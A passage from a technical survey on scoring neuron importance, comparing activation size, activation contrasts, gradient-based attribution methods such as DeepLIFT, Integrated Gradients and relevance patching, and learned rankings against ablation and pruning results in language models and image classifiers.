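The main objection is that a neuron can be strongly active without affecting the target output. On a given prompt, activation ranking gives the same order for every target, so after "The parents" it ranks neurons the same way for the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as for the log probability of an unrelated word. If different neurons drive these two outputs, the ranking must be wrong for at least one of them.

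Zhang and colleagues point out that a later layer may cancel a neuron's contribution to the output, and they recommend activation size only as a first screen before more rigorous tests. Wang and colleagues add that attention may filter out its contribution, that the neuron may oppose the output, and that it may respond to several unrelated things.

Wang and colleagues tested this by masking the top 1 percent of neurons in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Averaged over the four tasks, masking the neurons with the highest mean activation lowered performance by 8.9 percent in LLaVA and 12.0 percent in Qwen, while random masking lowered it by 1.2 and 2.0 percent. Their own method, which projects each neuron's contribution onto the correct answer and accounts for important attention heads, lowered it by 18.4 and 21.9 percent. Mean activation was much better than chance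 but missed many important neurons. These averages may be inaccurate, because the reported results for reading text are identical in the two models for each of the three activation baselines, which suggests a copying error.

The question-answering results do not have this problem, and they include a gradient-based method called QRNCA. In LLaVA, its top neurons lowered accuracy by 20.8 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for mean activation, which ignores the output. In Qwen the figures were closer, at 24.5 and 22.1 percent.

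### Encoded and used information

An older form of the objection rests on the difference between the information a network encodes and the information it uses. Around 2020, researchers often looked for important neurons with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a word from the network's activations. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) ranked neurons by the size of their weights in such a classifier. Each neuron in their study is one coordinate of a word's representation, not a unit inside an MLP. In BERT, an early language model, a probe retrained on 400 of the 9,984 neurons identified parts of speech with 95.9 percent accuracy, compared with 96.0 percent using all of them.

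This shows that the 400 neurons carry information about parts of speech, but not that BERT relies on them, because the experiment changed only the probe's input and left BERT's own predictions alone. A network can encode a property in neurons that its later layers do not use.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared two probe-based rankings with a simple one called Probeless. Probeless averages each neuron's activation for each value of a property, such as singular and plural, and ranks neurons by the difference between the averages. With more than two values, it adds up the absolute differences over all pairs. They then changed the activations of the top-ranked neurons in a multilingual version of BERT and checked whether its predicted word changed only in the intended way, as when "makes" becomes "made".

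Probeless was usually worse than the two probe-based rankings at finding neurons from which a probe could read the property, but usually better at finding neurons that changed BERT's predictions when modified. For grammatical number in Spanish, modifying 60 neurons from the Probeless ranking in layer 2 produced the intended kind of change in 35 percent of predictions. The better probe-based ranking reached 28 percent with 110 neurons.

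However, the way they changed the neurons favored Probeless. They moved each activation along the difference between the two averages, by up to eight times that difference. Probeless selects the neurons with the largest difference, which are therefore the ones this intervention moves furthest. When they set neurons to zero instead, there was no clear difference between the rankings, and in layer 2 they could typically zero about 400 of the 768 neurons without affecting the predictions. The experiment shows that the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses, but it is weaker evidence that differences in activation identify the information it uses.

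### Contrasts between sets of prompts

A contrast, such as Probeless, ranks neurons by how much their activation differs between two sets of inputs. Suppose one neuron averages 8.0 on grammatical questions and 7.9 on other text, while another averages 1.5 and 0.2. Mean activation ranks the first neuron higher, but the difference in means ranks the second higher, with 1.3 against 0.1. A contrast discards neurons that are equally active on both sets, often including those with the largest activations.

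*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* has the most direct comparison of contrast with raw size. It ranks neurons by "impact", a potentially misleading term for the change in a layer's own output when one column of its weight matrix is set to zero. This change equals the absolute value of that column's output and involves no gradient or later layer. For the up-projection, the matrix used here, impact is the absolute value of only one of the two factors in a neuron's activation in a gated MLP. A neuron can therefore have a high impact while the other factor keeps its activation near zero.

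The researchers first switched off the 20 highest-impact neurons in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, chosen using 10,000 random inputs. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 23.5 percentage points, from 60.6 to 37.1 percent. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Ranking neurons by activation size, without a contrast or a target, had therefore identified neurons the model relied on.

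They then switched off only 28 neurons, to see which parts of the larger set mattered most:

| How the researchers chose the 28 neurons | Average accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None switched off | 60.6% | – |
| At random, one per layer | 60.5% | 0.1 |
| Highest mean impact | 60.3% | 0.3 |
| Largest difference in impact | 42.8% | 17.8 |

The difference in the last row is between 10,000 examples from HellaSwag, a benchmark on continuing short narratives, and 10,000 random inputs. (The experiment's description says there were 28 neurons, but the heading in the results table says 25.) The neurons with the highest mean impact were hardly more important than random ones. Later layers may not use what these neurons add to the residual stream, or their other factor may keep their true activations small.

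The 28 neurons that the contrast found appear to matter for the model's operation in general, not just for continuing narratives. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell by 14.0 points, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 36.3 to 2.0 percent, and the other four benchmarks fell by 11.9 to 17.9 points. A contrast with random text can pick up such neurons if they respond to anything that sets the benchmark apart, including its format.

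Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Reasoning*, instead compared activations on correct and incorrect answers. They sampled many answers from a Llama model and kept the 25 percent of neurons that were active most often. From these they selected the 20 percent whose average activation was highest on correct answers relative to incorrect ones. This left 5 percent of all neurons, or about 23,000 in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Masking them reduced accuracy from 62.14 to 13.27 percent, whereas masking an equal number of random neurons reduced it to 41.89 percent.

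The selected neurons clearly mattered more than random ones, but the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from the contrast. The selected neurons all came from the most frequently active quarter, while the random set could include many that were rarely active, so masking them would have little effect. Drawing the random neurons from the same quarter would have separated the effect of the contrast from the effect of frequent activity. Zhu and colleagues also identified the neurons separately for each input, so the test does not show whether one set would matter across questions.

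Another test is to add to the activations of the selected neurons. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) averaged each neuron's activation over whole chains of reasoning and subtracted the average for incorrect chains from the average for correct ones. They kept only neurons whose average had opposite signs on correct and incorrect chains, then pushed these toward their values on correct chains whenever a separate classifier predicted a wrong answer. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 47.8 to 60.9 percent. Steering random neurons lowered accuracy, as did replacing the difference in means with a probe's weights. But the percentages correspond to 11 and 14 correct answers out of 23, and on GSM8K, a much larger set of easier problems, the gain was 0.8 points.

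These experiments show that activations can locate important neurons without any gradient, but not that the ranking can ignore the output. Sorting answers into correct and incorrect, or prompts into a benchmark and everything else, already adds information about the behavior of interest. The choice of prompts in such a contrast partly specifies that behavior, whereas Input X Gradient relies on the target to specify it.

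Activation contrast is most closely related to gradient attribution in attribution patching, which scores each neuron by (*h* − *h̃*) · ∂*F*/∂*h*. For a matched pair of prompts, the contrast is only the first factor, so it lacks the gradient that would filter out neurons that do not affect the answer. Neither the experiment with 28 neurons nor the masking test by Zhu and colleagues ranked neurons by the difference times the gradient, so their results do not show how many of the selected neurons this ranking would have removed.

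## The case that one gradient is not enough

Multiplying by the gradient filters out strongly active neurons that do not affect the target, but it can also filter out neurons that do. The score uses the gradient at the actual activation, and the gradient may change between that activation and the reference value. Several methods try to account for that whole range. They clearly do better on constructed examples, but there is less evidence that they rank a language model's neurons better.

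### Saturation, thresholds and cancellation

The target *F* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *h*) rises with *h* until *h* reaches 1, then stays at 1. At *h* = 2 the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, yet zeroing the neuron lowers *F* from 1 to 0. This failure, in which Input X Gradient gives an important neuron the same score as one that has no effect, is called saturation.

A threshold produces the opposite error. If *F* = ReLU(*h* − 10) and *h* = 10.1, the gradient is 1 and the score is 10.1, but zeroing the neuron lowers *F* by only 0.1. At *h* = 9.9 the score is 0, so a tiny change in activation moves the neuron from the bottom of the ranking to near the top. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) reports this effect in a network that classified DNA sequences. Gradient times input jumped once a stretch of DNA resembled a known pattern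 closely enough, and it gave some weak matches too much importance.

An inactive ReLU also blocks the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues gave an example in 2016 in which two inputs, both −1, produce an output of 0.1. When both inputs are at their reference value of 0, the output is 0.5. These numbers fit a hidden unit *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 2) and an output of 0.1 + 0.2*y*. Together, the two inputs switch the unit off and lower the output by 0.4, but both gradients are zero, so input × gradient gives each input a score of zero.

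The same 2016 paper shows a failure in a network trained to recognize DNA sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG. In one sequence, gradient times input missed the GATA pattern, while DeepLIFT, the method the paper proposes, found both patterns. This example is only an illustration, and a blocked gradient may not be the cause, because the network's hidden layers used a variant of ReLU that usually passes back some gradient for negative inputs.

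Cancellation can occur when a neuron raises the target along one path and lowers it along another. The 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues uses the minimum of two values, which a network can compute as

min(*h*₁, *h*₂) = *h*₁ − ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂)

If *h*₁ = 3 and *h*₂ = 2, the target is 2. The first neuron raises it at a rate of 1 directly and lowers it at a rate of 1 through the ReLU, so its gradient and score are 0. The second neuron scores 2. But zeroing either neuron lowers the target to 0, so each has an effect of 2.

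Attention can also saturate. When almost all of a head's attention falls on one token, a small change upstream barely shifts it, although a large change might shift it substantially. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GIM, whose developers consider this saturation a major reason that gradient scores fail in language models.

### DeepLIFT: differences from a reference

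DeepLIFT replaces slopes with ratios of differences. It runs the network on a reference input, such as an all-black image, and stores every activation. It then runs the network on the actual input and computes each activation's difference from its stored value, Δ*h*. It assigns a multiplier to each step, working backward from the output. For a linear step the multiplier is the weight, and for a nonlinear step from *x* to *y* it is Δ*y*/Δ*x*. Multipliers combine by the same chain rule as gradients, and a neuron's score is its multiplier times Δ*h*.

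In the saturation example, with a reference of 0, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, a ratio of 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the neuron's multiplier is also 0.5. Its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the correct drop.

In the inactive-ReLU example, the ratio is 2/3, and the inputs score about −0.13 and −0.27, which sum to the change of −0.4. DeepLIFT scores always sum to the difference between the actual output and the reference output. But as with LRP, an input's score need not match the effect of ablating that input alone. Here *x*₁ scores −0.13, but returning it alone to 0 has no effect, because the ReLU stays off and the output stays at 0.1.

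The ratio rule does not solve cancellation. In the minimum example, it gives the two neurons scores of 0 and 2, just as the gradient does. The 2017 paper adds a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative inputs to a nonlinear step separately. The ReLU in that example receives +3 from *h*₁ and −2 from *h*₂. The +3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 if added first and by 1 if added after the −2, for an average of 2. The −2 has no effect if added first and lowers the output by 2 if added second, for an average of −1. After adding the direct path, each neuron scores 1. This divides the target evenly but still understates each neuron's effect of 2, and no scores that sum to 2 could match both effects.

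DeepLIFT takes one backward pass, plus a forward pass on the reference input. But it needs a hand-written rule for every type of operation in the network. The rules also depend on how the network carries out a computation, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

### Integrated Gradients and conductance

Integrated Gradients (IG) keeps the ordinary gradient but measures it at many points. For a neuron with reference value *h̃*, the score is

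IG = (*h* − *h̃*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*h* dα, with the gradient taken at *h̃* + α(*h* − *h̃*)

In practice, a program sets the activation to *m* evenly spaced values between the reference and the actual activation, computes the gradient at each and averages them. For *F* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *h*), the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A finite number of steps gives an approximate result. Five steps, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, give a score of 0.8, and 25 steps give 0.96.

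If only one neuron moves along the path, IG equals its ablation effect exactly, because integrating a slope recovers the total change. But giving every neuron its own path would take more computation than ablating every neuron. Moving many neurons at once saves computation, but their scores then divide up a joint effect. Suppose both neurons in the minimum example rise together from 0, the first to 3 and the second to 2. The first stays above the second all the way, so its gradient is zero at every step and IG gives it 0, whereas it would score 2 on its own path.

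Another option is to interpolate the network's input and let the hidden activations follow. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined a neuron's conductance as the part of IG's attribution to the inputs that flows through the neuron:

conductance = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*h* · ∂*h*/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *x* is the actual input and *x*′ is the reference input. Computing this directly requires the derivative of the neuron with respect to every input, and Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their implementation scaled poorly.

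Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. As α rises from 0 to 1, input *i* moves at the constant rate *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ. By the chain rule, multiplying each rate by ∂*h*/∂*x*ᵢ and adding over the inputs gives d*h*/dα, the rate at which the neuron's own activation moves. The sum over inputs therefore disappears:

conductance = ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*h* · d*h*/dα dα

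Neuron Integrated Gradients applies IG to the hidden layer, along the path the activations take as the input changes. A program only has to multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step, and add the results.

Some software instead multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, which is correct only if the activation changes at a steady rate. Suppose a neuron's activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 2 in the second half, while its gradient is 3 in the first half and 1 in the second. Its conductance is 1 × 2 = 2, but the shortcut uses the average gradient of 2 and gives 2 × 2 = 4. The difference seems to matter little on language models, where *Matryoshka Attribution* reports that the two scores agree closely.

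### Relevance patching: one gradient in a linearized model

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one gradient, but it changes the backward pass that computes it. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time as another group and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, the program treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants, or "freezes" them:

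| Operation in Llama | Ordinary computation | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream | *x*ᵢ / √(ε + mean of *x*²) | Freeze the denominator |
| SiLU, the nonlinearity in the MLP | *x* · σ(*x*) | Freeze σ(*x*) |
| Attention | Σₖ *A*ₖ*v*ₖ | Freeze the attention weights *A*ₖ |
| Product of the two factors in a gated MLP | *a* · *b* | Halve the gradient to each factor |

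In the table, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The SiLU function, *x*·σ(*x*), has its minimum at *x* = −1.28, where it outputs −0.28. The ordinary gradient is zero there, so input × gradient is also zero. Freezing σ(*x*) at 0.22 makes the slope 0.22, and input × gradient becomes −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which matches the output. This slope is the output divided by the input, which is also DeepLIFT's ratio for a reference of zero.

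The last row is the half rule, which halves the gradient to each factor of a product. In the earlier example of two activations whose product is 6, full gradients would give each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving them gives each factor 3, so the total is 6 again. Without the half rule, the total would double at every gated MLP along a path. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT has an equivalent rule for products when the reference is zero.

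These changes make the scores sum to the output. If *f*(*x*) = Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, the gradient for *x*ᵢ is *w*ᵢ, and the products *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ add up to *f*(*x*). Freezing gives RMSNorm, SiLU and attention this property. The gated product is quadratic, so activation times gradient adds up to twice its value, and the half rule corrects for that. The scores of all the residual stream entries at a given depth then add up to the target, provided the reference is zero, there are no bias terms and the target is a logit or logit difference. The scores of one MLP's neurons add up only to the part that passes through that MLP, since the rest bypasses it in the residual stream. Papers on attribution use "completeness" to mean that the scores sum to the output, which is unrelated to the completeness of a set of neurons.

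The ordinary gradient lacks this property. RMSNorm divides a vector by its own size, so doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged. If we multiply the entries of the residual stream just before the final RMSNorm by their ordinary gradients, the products sum to about zero, whatever the logit is.

RelP changes only the backward pass. It still multiplies the gradient by the activation, or by the difference in activations when there is a second prompt. The half rule can make the estimate for a single unit worse. For example, zeroing either factor in the product of 3 and 2 lowers the result by 6. Activation times the ordinary gradient gives 6, but the half rule gives 3. Freezing the attention weights also hides any effect a neuron has by changing where later heads attend, so RelP may miss neurons whose main role is to direct attention.

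The methods differ in where they take the gradient and what they multiply it by:

| Score | Gradient | Multiplied by | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input X Gradient | At the actual activation | *h* | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | Replaced by ratios of differences | Δ*h* | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average over *m* points | Δ*h* | at least *m* |
| Conductance | At *m* interpolated inputs | Change in *h* at each step | *m* |
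| Relevance patching | At the actual activation, with frozen terms | *h* or Δ*h* | 1 |

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with Integrated Gradients in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of sentence:

| Position of the verb | Sentence | Changed version | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the subject | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
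| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

Each task had 300 pairs for scoring the neurons and 40 other pairs for testing them. The target was the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other form. The researchers averaged each neuron's score over the 300 pairs, using its activation on the changed sentence as the reference, and kept the top *k*. They then replaced every other candidate unit with its mean activation and measured faithfulness and completeness on the 40 test pairs. They repeated this for many values of *k*.

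With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. RelP did better than IG in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten. It also did better with zero as the reference and no second sentence, under both mean and zero ablation.

The researchers measured the hundredfold reduction from taking units before the down-projection with IG, so it did not depend on RelP. They found a similar reduction in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In Llama, neurons still did somewhat worse than the features of sparse autoencoders when the researchers used IG, but RelP closed that gap. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features.

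Many of the top neurons have a plausible role. In the sentences with a prepositional phrase, the top neurons at the subject are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the final position, the top neurons are in the last few layers and respond to the form of the verb.

But the agreement experiments leave out plain Input X Gradient, so they do not show how much the altered backward pass improves on the ordinary one. RelP's advantage over IG does not show this either, because IG with ten steps is not necessarily better than a single gradient.

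The nearest comparison in the paper's appendices covers connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not neurons. It uses the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which tests how well a method finds the parts of a model responsible for a task. On Llama, edge attribution patching, which multiplies a difference in activation by the ordinary gradient, tied with RelP, which changes the backward pass. Both had a faithfulness 0.08 away from 1 on average across circuit sizes, compared with 0.74 for random connections. Two versions of IG, which averages the gradient, were 0.10 and 0.16 away. Neither RelP nor IG improved on the ordinary gradient overall on this test.

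A later study of agreement, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), also leaves out the plain score. It used RelP to follow the neurons behind agreement as the model Pythia-1b trained. As a check, it ranked the finished model's neurons by IG with eight steps. The two rankings shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 MLP neurons in the circuit the study finally identified were in the top 35 of both. Because the study compares only these two remedies, it does not show whether the ordinary gradient would have found the same neurons.

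Yao and colleagues also tested variants of RelP. The top 50 neurons were the same, in the same order, whether the reference was zero or the other sentence. Letting the gradient flow through later MLPs, which they had blocked in their main analysis, kept 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024. The choice of method may therefore matter less for a small set of top neurons than for a large one.

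### Where the plain score is good enough

Saturation and cancellation can occur, but they may be too rare or too mild to change a ranking much. Some of the evidence for this comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed DeepLIFT, one of the more elaborate methods. In 2017, they compared methods by using each to choose pixels to erase so that a network would mistake one handwritten digit for another. IG did about as well as gradient times input, so they concluded that saturation and thresholds were uncommon problems on these images. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than both.

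In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues tested hidden neurons in the same network. In each of two layers, they took the 10 percent of neurons whose activations were furthest from their reference values and reset them to those values. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores:

| Score | Mean error, layer 1 | Mean error, layer 2 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 seconds |
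| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 seconds |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 seconds |

Averaging the gradient took about 40 times as long as using the plain gradient and did not improve the results, although the paper notes that better batching would have reduced the running time. DeepLIFT's advantage in the second layer suggests that the plain gradient missed something, perhaps cancellation, which DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule handles but a shared integrated gradients path does not. The paper warns that the plain score may not do as well elsewhere and recommends against using it in most cases because of saturation.

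Dhamdhere and colleagues tested a much larger image classifier by removing single filters. On 100 images, they correlated the scores of each method's top ten filters with the drop in the predicted label's score when they removed each filter. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient × activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They argue that the test favors gradient × activation because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. But this is the right test if the goal is to predict the effect of removing one unit, and gradient × activation did better than conductance despite being simpler.

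Conductance did better on the other test, which used a method's top filters to train a new classifier on five image labels. With five filters, average accuracy over four sets of labels was 68.9 percent for conductance, 56.9 percent for gradient × activation and 46.5 percent for activation. With 20 filters, conductance and gradient × activation were close, at 87.8 and 84.4 percent. The test measures how much information the filters carry about the label, not whether the original network depends on them.

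### Learning the ranking

All of these methods score units by a fixed formula. Matryoshka attribution instead learns a ranking by testing sets of units, and it takes its name from nested Russian dolls because each smaller set lies inside the larger ones. It starts with a score of zero for every unit and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random number *k* of units to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*, with higher weights for higher scores.
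3. Run the model with each unit set to a mixture of its normal value and its value on a second prompt, in proportion to its weight.
4. Compute how well the model still gives the original answer, and use the gradient to adjust the scores.

All scores are equal on the first step, so every unit has the same weight and the model is somewhere on the straight path between the two prompts. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that, with the simplest update, the expected scores after this step are a weighted form of Integrated Gradients, up to a constant. Later steps can account for which units are already in the set, which no fixed average of gradients does.

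They tested the methods on the same benchmark, MIB, with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units. The measure is the average faithfulness over sets of different sizes:

| Ranking | Backward passes per task | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | about 0.25 |
| Input X Gradient, with the second prompt as reference | 100–1,000 | 0.46 |
| Relevance patching | 100–1,000 | 0.72 |
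| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | 2.06 |

The strongest evidence here against the plain score is that it did no better than chance on one task in three of the four models. But AttnLRP matched IG with a single backward pass per example. AttnLRP resembles RelP, except that it also lets some gradient through the attention weights. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues let the ordinary gradient flow through those weights in RelP, its average rose from 0.72 to 0.85. One gradient may therefore be enough if the backward pass handles attention well.

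A set of units that reproduced the model perfectly at every size would average about 1. A value of 2.06 means the selected units favor the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, probably because the ranking leaves out units that oppose it. The highest value is therefore not the most faithful reproduction, though 0.46 is low whether the goal is a high value or one near 1. The poorer gradient methods differed from Matryoshka mainly on MLP blocks. Replacing a block's whole output is a larger change than replacing one neuron's activation, so the gradient's errors may be smaller for neurons.

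For individual neurons, Matryoshka again had the highest average faithfulness. On a second measure, which rewards small sets that preserve the correct answer, it beat IG for some kinds of unit and was slightly behind for others. Matryoshka took 5,000 training steps on neurons. In some tests it did worse than IG until the researchers changed a setting of the training algorithm.

Unlike Input X Gradient estimates, the learned scores are not in the units of the target. Adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, so only the differences between them matter. The method also learns one ranking for a whole set of prompts, while Input X Gradient gives a separate estimate for each prompt, which a researcher can check by ablating the neuron.

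## Which score best predicts the effect of removing one unit

We can test a score by removing each unit in turn, recording how much the output changes, and comparing the units' ranking by that change with their ranking by score. This takes a separate run for every unit, so most tests use small networks or a few prompts. In image classifiers, activation times gradient usually matches the true ranking better than activation alone, but the margin varies widely. In language models, the plain gradient estimate works well for single neurons but is much less reliable for whole MLP blocks.

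### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of unit *i*, and there are *N* units, then

*S* = 1 − 6 · Σ*d*ᵢ² / [*N*(*N*² − 1)]

*S* is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for a random order. In the earlier three-neuron example, zeroing the neurons one at a time changed the target by 1, 3 and 2 in absolute size. The ranks by activation differ from the true ranks by 2, 1 and 1, so *S* = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Ranking by gradient gives 0.5, and ranking by the product of the two gives 1.

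Correlation between a score and the effect of removing each unit counts every unit equally. A score can therefore correlate well by ranking thousands of unimportant units correctly, even if it misranks the few that matter most. This makes correlation a better measure for pruning, which depends on identifying the least important units, than for finding the neurons that drive an output.

### Feature maps in image classifiers

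In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues ran this test on VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 feature maps, after fine-tuning it to recognize 200 species of birds. They removed each map in turn and ranked the maps by the absolute change in the training loss. They repeated the test with pictures of flowers and with a smaller network, AlexNet, which they also tested on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. The table gives the rank correlations across all layers, after the researchers had rescaled the scores within each layer:

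| Network and images | Activation × gradient | Mean activation | Standard deviation of activation | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

A random order had a correlation of 0.0. On birds and flowers, activation alone was much closer to the product than to chance, but on ImageNet it was hardly better than chance. Dhamdhere and colleagues also found activation hardly better than chance in another image classifier. Activation may work better on birds because a network fine-tuned on them no longer needs many of its feature maps, and low activation identifies the unused ones. A network that has to recognize all kinds of objects may have few unused maps.

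On ImageNet, the product had only a small lead within single layers. Its average correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.57 for the size of the weights, which requires no images, and 0.09 for mean activation. Across layers and without rescaling, weight size reached 0.67 and the second-order score from *Optimal Brain Damage* reached 0.72, both higher than the product's best result.

Molchanov and colleagues found that the product rose with both activation and gradient across all the feature maps in VGG-16. Among the tenth of maps with the lowest products, it followed activation much more closely. This is consistent with the fact that a small activation limits how large the product can be. When they combined mean activation with the product, the correlation with the true effects of removal barely improved, so activation seems to add little information beyond the product.

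Accuracy also varied with depth. In VGG-16 on birds, the product's correlation was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last. Mean activation also reached 0.77 in the last layer.

### Comparing scores from different layers

Without rescaling, the product's correlation across the layers of VGG-16 was only 0.14 on birds and 0.02 on flowers, while its average correlation within layers was 0.73 and 0.60. The raw scores ranked the maps within each layer fairly well but were badly out of proportion between layers. Pruning by raw score would have removed too many maps from some layers and too few from others.

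This is surprising, because all the scores estimate changes in the same loss and should be comparable. Part of the problem may be that Molchanov and colleagues averaged the product over the positions in a feature map, while the first-order estimate for removing the whole map is the sum. With images of 224 by 224 pixels, a map has 50,176 positions in VGG-16's first layers and 196 in its last convolutional layers, so averaging shrinks the early scores 256 times as much as the late ones. It doesn't change the ranking within a layer, where all maps are the same size.

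A later version of the score avoids the average. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, put a gate on each feature map, as Mozer and Smolensky had done with units. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is the activation times the gradient, summed over all positions in the map. The researchers squared the result and compared it with the true effect of removing each filter from three ImageNet classifiers. These are the rank correlations across layers:

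| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative with respect to a gate | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| 2016 version of activation × gradient | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |
| Size of weights | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |

Without rescaling, the new score predicted the sizes of the effects as well as their order. Its Pearson correlation with the true effects was 0.925 for ResNet-101 and 0.967 for DenseNet-201, but only 0.798 for VGG11-BN. The researchers measured the true effects on training images, but effects measured on test images correlated with these at 0.957.

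The sum over positions cannot be the only reason for the improvement, since the older version also did worse within single layers, where it was slightly behind weight size in all three networks. Another reason is where in the network one takes the product. These networks contain batch normalization, which subtracts each map's average over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. In ResNet-18, a smaller network, the score's correlation for the first convolution in each block was 0.955 when the gate came after batch normalization and 0.275 when it came before.

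This is probably because batch normalization undoes any change in a map's scale. Doubling every value in a map just before this step leaves the step's output almost unchanged, so the derivative with respect to the gate is close to zero however important the map is. The problem is milder in language models because RMSNorm rescales the whole residual stream together, which does not cancel a change in one neuron. Averaging over positions is also not a problem when researchers score a neuron at a single token position.

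The 2019 ImageNet comparison shows that two calculations based on the same formula can differ more than the product and mean activation did in most of the 2016 tests. It does not include a ranking by activation.

### How retraining changes the comparison

Many pruning studies instead compare scores by removing a large share of the units, retraining the network as they go, and reporting its final accuracy. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues did this with AlexNet on ImageNet, retraining for 100 updates after each removal. Ranking by the product kept accuracy 1 to 10 percentage points above random removal when the same number of feature maps was removed, but only 0 to 4 points above it when the saving in computation was the same. Raising the number of updates to 1,000 improved the results considerably for both methods.

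Retraining narrows the gap because it changes the remaining weights, which can compensate for the removed units. A feature map may have been essential to the original network and still be easy to replace. Accuracy after retraining therefore depends on how well the smaller network can relearn the task, and doesn't directly measure what each map contributed before its removal.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Speeding Up Convolutional Networks Pruning with Coarse Ranking*, show that the exact order can matter little. In each round of pruning on AlexNet, they removed either the ten filters with the lowest products or the ten ranked 11–20, 21–30 or 31–40 from the bottom. Accuracy after retraining was almost identical in all four cases. All of these filters had low scores, so the experiment shows only that retraining hid differences within the lower part of the ranking, not that the ranking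 was useless. The order was also not very stable. Two rankings of VGG-16's filters on ImageNet, computed with the same settings but with the images shuffled, had a correlation of 0.69.

*Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) pruned networks using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that follows only positive contributions. With retraining, this score was competitive with or better than the others, which included activation times gradient. Without retraining, it clearly outperformed them on every dataset.

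Retraining does not always bring random removal close to the other methods. In the 2019 study, Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-20, a small classifier, until about 35 percent of the filters in the affected layers were left. After retraining, accuracy was 89.8 percent with their first-order score, 71.5 percent with random removal and 62.0 percent with removal by weight size. Ranking filters by the true effect of removing each one gave 89.7 percent, no better than the first-order score.

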